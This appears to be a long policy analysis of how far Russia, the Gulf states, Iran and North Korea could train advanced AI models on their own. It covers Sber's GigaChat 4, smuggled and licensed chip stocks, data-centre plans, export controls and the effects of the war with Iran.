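Sber, Russia's largest bank, is just over half state-owned and develops the GigaChat models. It released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 and published the weights. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the model has 708 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, eight of which process each token. Sber also raised its target for training text from about 11 trillion tokens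 to 20 trillion.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the example run of 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation it would take 8,000 H100s three weeks, or 2,000 H100s just under three months, and cost about $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Later reinforcement learning would add to this.

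Sber, at least, has probably trained such models itself, though some analysts doubt that any Russian company can. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Russian companies have too few chips to do more than adapt existing models, and cites reports that Sber's and Yandex's products of 2024 and 2025 were adapted from Chinese ones. But *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, Sber's description of an earlier flagship, says that DeepSeek V3 inspired the design but that Sber trained the model from scratch on its own text. Sber has also published copies of GigaChat 4 saved partway through training, which would make a Chinese starting point harder to hide. And Russia is known to have more than enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

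Yandex both builds on open-source models and trains its own from scratch. Its older models were called YandexGPT, and its newer ones are called Alice AI. According to LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, the main Alice AI model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and Yandex made it by training open-source weights further on its own data. In September 2026 Yandex also released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it had trained entirely from scratch. This model is much smaller, with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, according to Монахова in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*. Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes it as an experiment to test design choices for a future reasoning model.

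T-Bank, a large private bank, openly builds its language models on Chinese ones. It based its first T-lite and T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen 3. The bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. If that is right, a company that only wants a good Russian-speaking assistant can hardly justify paying up to ten times as much to train its own.

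### How far behind the frontier is GigaChat 4?

The table compares GigaChat 4 with DeepSeek V4.1, a Chinese open-weight model, on four tests. The last column shows the first leading American model to reach about the same score, according to the developers' own announcements.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 | First American model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.9% | not given | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
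| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71.3% | 61.8% | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 23.9% | 43.4% | Grok 4, July 2025 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.4% | 74.3% | not known |

The dates imply a lag of nine to sixteen months. The true lag is probably towards the upper end or beyond it, because SWE-bench is an old test that every developer has had time to prepare for. On DeepSWE, GigaChat 4 scored less than half as high as the DeepSeek model. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

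ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026) reports Sber's statement that GigaChat 4 has joined the leading group of open models. Sber includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B in that group. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted version of the Qwen model 147 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The best model at the time had 173 points, and 82 models ranked above Qwen's.

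Yandex mostly compares its products with small models. It says Alice AI LLM Flash gave better answers than GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of business tasks (www1.ru, *Yandex challenges GPT*, 2026). Such comparisons may matter to customers, but they are weak evidence of how far Yandex is from the frontier.

Sber is improving quickly, though. Its July 2026 flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2, which was then about seven months old. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's model card on Hugging Face, reports an average across 15 tests of 60.1 for GigaChat and 61.0 for DeepSeek. The previous GigaChat averaged 46.2. Most of that gain came after the main stage of training, since the average on general tests before fine-tuning rose only from 69.6 to 72.3. Sber calls online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps learning from its own newest answers, the main addition to this release. DeepSeek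 had published its method for training reasoning models eighteen months earlier. Later training depends more on good tasks and skilled engineers than on huge numbers of chips, so Sber can probably keep catching up this way for a while.

### Putin's three countries

President Vladimir Putin said in late May 2026 that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive uses such as government and defence (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, Reuters, early June 2026).

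It is hard to find a reading of Putin's statement that includes Russia and leaves out France. If he meant the ability to train a large model from scratch, more than three countries can do it. France's Mistral does, and Mistral 4 Large scored 77.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Sber's own comparison, ahead of GigaChat 4. Developers in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have trained large models too. If he also meant independence from foreign hardware, Russia doesn't qualify, because its developers rely on American chips.

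The claim is closer to the truth if it is about control. No foreign company can switch off GigaChat or change how it answers. But any government can get the same control by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

The Russian leadership may not be aiming for the frontier. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters that its AI would at first be "slower and not as smart" as the leading models, but would suit the values of the countries that bought it. He also thought that models had reached a saturation point in size and that the next step was to compress them. Less than six months later, though, Sber released a flagship two-thirds larger than the last one. The same day, Putin promised to keep betting on sovereign foundation models, according to RT's *Путин* (2026). But РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports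 that Putin, who used to say that a monopoly in AI would make its owner ruler of the world, now thinks that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority.

### The chips Russia has

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, before it had shipped any H100s, so every H100 in the country came through intermediaries. The largest documented shipments went through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 Dell servers to Russian trading firms between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Of these, 998 contained H100s, eight to a server, for a total of 7,984 chips.

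That is about 0.5% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The example run takes 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, so it would occupy all of these chips for about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Sber used for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, could cut this to about seven months if utilisation stayed the same. In both cases, the chips would be unavailable for experiments or customers during the run.

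Older machines add a little computing power. Moscow State University opened a supercomputer called MSU-270 in 2023 and reported a peak speed for AI work of 400 petaflops (4 × 10^17 operations a second). That equals 100 to 400 H100s, depending on the number format used for the figure. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Yandex had built three supercomputers with almost 3,800 Nvidia A100s, and Sber had one with about 700 more. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so these chips equal about 1,400 H100s if they all still work. The older machines bring the documented total to just under 10,000 H100-equivalents.

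The real number must be higher, because the Indian records cover only one exporter and five months. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip diversion to China is discovered. At the same rate, Russia would have about 32,000 H100s. But India publishes unusually detailed trade records, so journalists may well have found a larger share. A reasonable guess is that Russia has 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, spread among several owners.

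GigaChat 4 fits the lower half of that range better. With 30,000 H100s, Sber could have trained it in less than a week and would have had good reason to train a bigger model. But Sber may have needed its chips for customers and experiments.

Russia would also need data centre space for more smuggled servers. The Russia Program puts the grid-connected capacity of all Russian data centres at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, and reports that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years. Sixty megawatts would power about 30,000 H100s. The state could avoid this delay by building next to a power station in Siberia.

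### Sber's search for Chinese chips

On 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that Sber hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). Gref did not name a chip, but the most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family.

Sber would have to join a long queue. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth of one version, the 950PR, and Alibaba and Tencent want large numbers too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Huawei can't easily make more, because SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished processors. Huawei did not expect to ship the 950DT, the version meant for training, until the last quarter of 2026.

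Even so, a small allocation would make a big difference to Russia. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is about 8,800 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Russia's documented stock. Whether Sber gets it is a political decision. The joint declaration that Putin and Xi Jinping signed during the visit called for closer cooperation on AI, which falls well short of a contract to deliver chips. Six months later, Sber still listed two servers with eight H100s each as the hardware for running GigaChat 4.

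Huawei may also fear American retaliation. The Russian government has looked into having SMIC and another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, make Russian-designed processors, but according to The Russia Program both are unwilling because the United States could impose secondary sanctions on them. Huawei has less to lose because it is already under American export controls, but it still sells phones and network equipment around the world and needs banks to process the payments.

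If the chips did arrive, Russian engineers would have to rewrite much of their software. Vedyakhin called CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, one of the secrets of the company's success, and said any other chip would struggle to set a new standard. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips suggests the rewrite would delay Sber by months.

### What Russian factories can make

Russia cannot make an AI chip and won't be able to this decade. Before 2022 it had two notable processor designers, MCST (which designs the Elbrus line) and Baikal Electronics. TSMC made chips for both but stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors faster than 25 megahertz, a speed that ordinary desktop computers passed around 1990. More than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors stayed in Taiwan, but they were general-purpose processors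 and would have done little for AI training even if all had been delivered.

In January 2026 Sber paid 27 billion roubles, about $356 million, for 41.9% of Element, which makes roughly half of Russia's microelectronics. Element's factories mostly supply the defence industry and other manufacturers. Russia's most advanced plans are for 65-nanometre production by 2030, which Tom's Hardware puts about 25 years behind the leading edge.

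A 65-nanometre Intel processor from 2006 had about 2 million transistors per square millimetre, and an H100 has about 98 million. At the older density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover more than half of a 300-millimetre wafer, the largest size that factories use. A Russian designer would have to split the work among dozens of slow chips, which would use far more electricity and lose much of their time to passing data between them. Russia could make such chips for missiles and drones, but it would get more computing power for its money by buying smuggled chips.

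### Self-reliance or dependence on China?

The case for self-reliance rests mainly on Sber. It has trained several generations of large models under sanctions, designed its own mix of attention layers for GigaChat 3.5, and narrowed the gap with its Chinese rivals. Government policy now gives Sber and Yandex more reason to train from scratch. For a decade, a product could qualify as Russian software even if it consisted largely of foreign open-source code, but separate, stricter criteria for AI products came into force in March 2026.

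But Russia had much of this ability before the sanctions. In June 2022, Yandex published YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model it had trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. OpenAI's somewhat larger GPT-3 had come out two years earlier. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's own researchers, attributes the shortage of Russian-language foundation models mainly to the computing resources they require. Sanctions have made those resources scarcer and more expensive. They may have given Russian companies a captive domestic market, but they are unlikely to have made training easier.

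Russian developers also rely on Chinese research. GigaChat 4 handles long documents with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek published, and GigaChat 3 borrowed three main features of DeepSeek V3. T-Bank and Yandex went further and started from other developers' weights. In a 2024 survey that The Russia Program cites, 30% of companies said replacing Western software had in practice meant switching to Chinese products.

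This dependence matters more for chips than for published models and research. Beijing can't take back weights or papers that are already public, so Russian banks could keep using Qwen even if Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, though they would fall behind. A Russian programme built on Huawei hardware would need new deliveries every year. The Russia Program concludes that Russia will stay dependent on foreign technology and that the only question is which country's. That is right for hardware, but in training methods Russia can do the work itself, though it takes many of its ideas from abroad.

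### What Russia could train by the end of 2026

With its roughly 10,000 publicly documented H100-equivalents, Russia could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, twice the size of GigaChat 4's, in about five weeks. It could probably do this every few months and still have chips left for experiments. The resulting models would be better than GigaChat 4 but would most likely stay a year or more behind the frontier.

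A training run of 10^26 FLOP is possible but would be a national project. The Kremlin would have to take chips from banks and Yandex and gather them on one or a few sites. With 30,000 H100s, the run would take nearly four months. Adding experiments at the ratios Denain and Wu found would extend the whole programme to between fifteen months and three years, and the frontier would have advanced by then. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute, so a Russian team that knew Anthropic's methods could get much further with the same chips, but there is no sign that any Russian team knows them.

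Russia already matters, though, for an agreement that restricts training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and GigaChat 4 took about five times that. If the United States and China stopped at that limit, Russia could pass them using only the chips it already has.

China's current help to Russia costs Beijing nothing. Kimi K3 is free to download and is probably a better model than GigaChat 4. Eight thousand H100s have enough memory for about 200 copies of it. A Russian intelligence agency that wanted the best model it could run itself would therefore do better with K3 than with anything Sber has trained.

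Russia could get close to the frontier only if China supplied tens of thousands of training chips a year and engineers to make them work. A cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger site would be enough to train one 10^26 FLOP model a year and run the experiments for it. Such a cluster is unlikely to be ready before 2028 even if Beijing agreed now, because SMIC's production cycle is eight months and Horinger took 34 months to build.

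## How far could the Gulf states get if their partners withdrew?

The United Arab Emirates could probably train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by itself if it kept the chips due to start running at the end of 2026. Saudi Arabia has equally large plans but fewer finished sites and weaker models. Neither could stay close to the frontier for long, because both buy nearly all their advanced chips from American companies.

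### The Emirati programme

Two public institutions in Abu Dhabi train the UAE's best-known models. One, the Technology Innovation Institute, makes the Falcon series. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, which implies about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. It led Hugging Face's ranking of open models at the time, but the institute trained it on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. Later Falcon models are smaller.

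The Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI makes the K2 models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models). It built the first K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 2025. Three months later it released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Russia's GigaChat 4 and five times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

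In the university's own tests, K2-V2 beat a Qwen model from September 2024 and came close to one from April 2025. It was therefore 8 to 15 months behind Chinese open-weight models, and further behind the frontier, when it was released in December 2025.

The Emirates spend far more on data centres than on models. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company that the Emirati president's brother Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls, leads the project's consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables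 a security threat* reports that Microsoft has separately committed $15.2 billion to the country.

The number of chips is much smaller than the announcements suggest. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* puts the campus's supply at up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and Reuters reported in 2025 that G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. In November 2025 the US authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip, according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so this licence covers roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents.

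A licence doesn't show how many chips have arrived. The best-documented chips in the UAE belong to Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. The installed and licensed chips together equal about 26,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists no chips running at the new campus. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to open in December with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the campus to reach its full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, around January 2028. But its latest satellite image is a year old, and a similar data centre in nearby Ajman is more than a year late. The data centres now operating in the Emirates have a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات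 مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

### The Saudi programme

Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up Humain in 2025 to build data centres, sell computing and train models. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November 2025, Humain announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and hours later it received a licence for 35,000. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports a further plan from October 2026 for around 27,000 Nvidia processors and up to 84 megawatts, with the large deployments starting in mid-2027.

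A joint venture between AMD, Cisco and Humain already serves customers in Saudi Arabia using processors from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the venture plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach a gigawatt in total by 2030. But in October 2026 Humain was still looking for a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Large AI sites usually take more than a year to build, so this one is unlikely to open before 2028.

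Humain has raised far less money than its plans require. Its planned 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports another $667 million, and Latitude Media mentions a $10 billion partnership with Google. Together, these sums would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. The sovereign fund could add more, but it also has to finance the kingdom's other building projects.

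The Saudi model is ALLaM, which the state's data and AI authority began and Humain took over. The authority built most of the early versions, including the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model, by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic and English text. It trained only a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. In August 2025, Humain launched an Arabic chatbot that runs on a 34-billion-parameter version. ALLaM's main strength is Arabic. Saudi Arabia has less published experience with large training runs than the Emirates or Russia.

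### Who controls the chips?

American companies will use much of the new computing power in both countries, even where a Gulf company owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips planned for Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. Elon Musk's xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain divides the 27,000 processors in proportion to power, about 11,000 will be left for everyone else. The first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, is Nebius, the cloud company that grew out of Yandex's former Dutch parent, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

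American export law is stricter with Saudi Arabia than with the Emirates. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so its companies need a licence for advanced chips, and Humain has to meet security and reporting conditions to use the one it has. The Emirates were in the same group until July 2026, when BIS moved them to a more favoured one. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and the armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have the same right, as do their subsidiaries.

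This exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. An Emirati ministry could in principle buy a large training cluster, but only if every user of the chips was an approved organisation. That might exclude the research institutes that know how to train models, unless they count as government agencies or BIS approves them.

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can also buy chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply for a new approval. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A sale would make the Emirates' main AI company one of the American partners that could withdraw.

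G42 had already made large concessions. It removed its Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and the Emirates later agreed to cut AI ties with China in exchange for American chips. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the US government still left G42 out of the first approvals for Nvidia exports to the Emirates.

G42 now keeps its advanced chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules that follow American guidelines. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 G42 also built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an April statement in which Washington promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Officials would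 probably notice if G42 moved its chips or gave them to a different user, so it would be hard to prepare secretly for a break with the United States.

### What the war with Iran did

The American and Israeli war with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to Ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April the Iranian military published a video that appeared to show where Stargate UAE was being built. Reuters confirmed that the site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

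The Emirates are now redesigning the campus. Reuters's sources say the first phase will go ahead with extra protection, while the remaining 4 gigawatts will probably be spread over several sites. Officials are considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

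Spreading the data centres across several sites should not harm training much, because the fibre to connect them costs little compared with the data centres. Backup power, cooling and blast-resistant concrete at each site would probably cost more than the fibre.

Deliveries of heavy equipment are also vulnerable. Chips can come by air, but most heavy transformers, turbines and chillers come by sea, and ships bound for Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast have to pass Iran in the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both have ports outside the strait, but equipment landed there has to travel farther by road. Neom, on the Red Sea, avoids this problem.

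Investors don't appear to have pulled out. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's regional plans "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), and G42 says construction is on schedule, though both companies have an interest in sounding calm. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

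But the war seems to have helped the Emirates in Washington. The July rule that eased their access to chips cites their role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

### What would stop and what would continue

Washington could quickly withdraw its approvals and tell American companies to leave. The July rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register, with no public comment period, and BIS could reverse it the same way.

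New chips would stop arriving immediately, including those already on order. American developers would switch off access to their closed models, as Anthropic did worldwide with its two most advanced in June 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could lock the Emirates out of the cloud systems they manage. G42 would lose any computing it rents in the United States, such as the 20 megawatts that Core42 took in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). Twenty megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 H100s.

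Chips that the Gulf companies own and run themselves would keep working. The Nvidia software already installed on them would too, but new versions and security fixes would stop. Local engineers could still download Chinese open-weight models and continue training them. Power stations and cooling plants would run as before, at least until they needed American parts.

Hardware faults would reduce the Gulf states' computing capacity more slowly. In Meta's Llama 3 run, 220 of the 419 interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault each year. Engineers can fix some faults with a restart and take spare parts from other machines, so the permanent loss would be smaller. New liquid-cooled racks may be harder to repair without the manufacturer.

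The date when the partners withdrew would matter much more than repairs. The table shows what three possible chip stocks could do, using the earlier estimate of 80 million H100-hours for the example run. It compares the first two with Colossus 2, the largest site today, and the third with the largest site planned for January 2028. The rows can't be added together because G42 may use its licensed chips at Stargate UAE, in which case they would be counted twice.

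| Chips in place when the partners leave | H100-equivalents | Time for one 10^26 FLOP run | Share of the largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 licensed GB300s, all delivered (G42 or Humain) | 88,000 | 38 days | 6% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts (due December 2026) | 253,000 | 13 days | 17% |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt (about January 2028) | 2,021,000 | under 2 days | 55% |

Even the smallest stock of chips is close to the upper end of the 40,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents that a one-model programme needs. With the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the Emirates could carry out roughly three to six such programmes a year. They would have to take the computing capacity from OpenAI, which would break a contract even if G42 owns the chips. They would also have to keep the foreign researchers who do much of the work. Their largest training run so far has been only a twentieth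 of this size.

If the record for computing capacity at a single site keeps doubling every seven to ten months, the installed 253,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 17% of that record to 2% or 3% in two years. The models would fall behind more slowly, because better methods get more out of the same chips. If the leaders' training runs and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, as in the earlier illustration, a state with a fixed stock of chips would fall another six months behind each year, or a full year if none of the new methods reached it.

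A Gulf state could also replace its American partners with Chinese ones. It could easily afford a site like Huawei's at Horinger, but Huawei has few training chips to spare and its sites are slow to build. For the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, turning to China would also put at risk their currencies' pegs to the dollar and the American air defences they rely on, which they have just needed against Iran.

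### Are they the likeliest new frontier states?

Those who expect the Gulf states to reach the frontier point to their money and energy, and to the trouble American developers have building data centres at home. The Baker Institute (2026), a think tank in Texas, argues that the AI race extends beyond the United States and China and that the Gulf states play a major role in it. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. It argues that this opposition is pushing American companies to look abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are competing for their business.

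This explains why data centres may go to the Gulf, but a country does not learn to build frontier models by hosting a foreign company's computers. OpenAI can use Stargate UAE without teaching anyone in Abu Dhabi how it trains its models.

Energy is also a less secure advantage than it looks. At full capacity, the five-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Emirates would need new power stations for it, which would take years to build and would need protection from missiles too.

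A better argument for the Gulf is that its partners also depend on it. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington needs the Gulf in order to expand AI quickly and the Gulf needs American technology to diversify its economies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that current investments could become dependencies that are very hard to reverse.

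However, the Emirates depend on their American partners much more than those partners depend on them. The full Stargate UAE would have more compute than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's compute triples each year, as its spending has, the completed site will provide only about an eighth of the company's total. If the partners withdrew, OpenAI could carry on without the site, but the Emirates would lose their source of new chips and their access to the best American models.

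Congress could weaken the Gulf's position further. Hancock reports that legislators want to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Nvidia deals depend on agreements between governments. This protects the deals from changes at Nvidia, but it also means they would be among the first things harmed if the governments fell out.

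For now, the sceptics have the better case. Gulf money has bought licences, buildings and shares in American companies, but there is no sign in the published models that it has bought a frontier research programme. If their partners withdrew in the next year, Saudi Arabia would have a modest stock of chips and a good Arabic model, while the Emirates would have a real chance of training one model at California's threshold before falling steadily behind.

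That could change by 2028. If the Emirates owned two million H100-equivalents, they would have enough for years of serious research, even with no further deliveries. Today, a joint project could probably persuade the Emirates to accept its rules by threatening to cut off their chip supply, but that threat will weaken as more data centers open.

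## How far could Iran and North Korea get?

Neither Iran nor North Korea is likely to train a frontier model this decade unless China supplies the chips. Both can run and adapt models that other countries publish, and hackers working for each government already use American models.

There is little public evidence on either programme. Most of what outsiders know about Iran's programme comes from the officials promoting it. Information on North Korea's comes from academic papers, state media, reports from governments that monitor sanctions, and traces that hackers leave on servers.

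### Iran's national AI platform

Iran's main public project is a national AI platform overseen by Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology. Work began in October 2024, and officials showed a prototype in March 2025. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* lists its parts as a computing cluster, language models and models that also handle images. Several institutions are building it, including Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which is under sanctions from several governments. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes involved, said the platform does not call on any foreign company's models and would keep working on Iran's national network if the country lost its internet connection. Working offline has practical value because the government itself cut off most internet access during the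 June 2025 war with Israel.

The platform can run without foreign servers, but it still depends on foreign research. Officials say it uses open-source technology, and *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, from the Iranian government agency CISTC, describes a strategy of adapting successful foreign models to Iran. Afshin has also promised a large open-source Persian language model.

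CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* gives March 2026 as the planned date for the platform's final release. The war with the United States and Israel started on 28 February, and there is no good public evidence that the platform came out on time or of how well it works.

### Iran's chips and universities

Nobody outside the Iranian government seems to know what chips the platform uses. When Afshin announced plans for the country's first data centre with AI chips, Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* noted that it was unclear which ones Iran could get under American sanctions. Afshin later said that officials had procured the necessary equipment and were trying to bring all the chips online by late September, according to *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* in Iran Daily, a government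 newspaper. He allowed for a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". No published count of chips backs up his account.

Iranian universities have obtained restricted chips before. In 2007 Amirkabir University of Technology said it had built a supercomputer from 216 AMD processors, which AMD could not lawfully sell to Iran. In 2021 the same university unveiled Simorgh, a 0.56-petaflop machine. Between 8 and 17 H100s would match its speed in the high-precision arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use.

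Iran may have far more than that by now. If it had 1,000 H100s, an eighth of the number one Indian exporter sent to Russia in five months, the example run of 10^26 FLOP would take about nine years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 33 days.

Iran is much stronger in AI talent than in chips. It usually ranks among the top twenty countries by number of AI papers, but its published language models are small adaptations of foreign ones. For PersianMind, released in 2024, University of Tehran researchers added Persian vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on about 2 billion tokens of Persian text. Sber's target for GigaChat 4 was 10,000 times as many tokens. The Tehran company Part AI similarly built its Dorna models on Llama 3. Adapting foreign models is useful and probably the sensible choice for a country with few chips, but it gives engineers no practice in running a cluster of thousands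 of chips.

### Sanctions and war

New American sanctions have made it riskier to supply Iran. In August 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced what the department called "an economic onslaught". Reuters' *What's included in the new US sanctions campaign to pressure Iran's economy?* (2026) explains that the campaign combined new sanctions with threats against Iran's trading partners, but named no countries and held back some of the harshest penalties. According to Al-Monitor's *Economic D-day's tech risks* (2026), technology and digital assets are among five sectors now at risk of secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran. A broker selling Iran AI servers for cryptocurrency would risk sanctions over both the servers and the payment.

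The war has probably done more damage than the sanctions, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. Dubai was long a main route for restricted goods into Iran, and Iran has since fired missiles at the Emirates. Repairs and weapons now compete with research for money and foreign currency. A large data centre would also be an easy target for American or Israeli aircraft. Electricity would be a constraint only for a much bigger programme than Iran is known to have. A thousand H100s need about 2 megawatts, which even a country with regular summer blackouts can supply.

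### North Korean research and hardware

North Korea publishes very little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 publications from 2017 to 2023, about 23 a year, which put the country 145th in the world. A 2016 UN Security Council resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found active work in government, universities and industry, but warned that any evaluation of current capabilities would be "extremely speculative".

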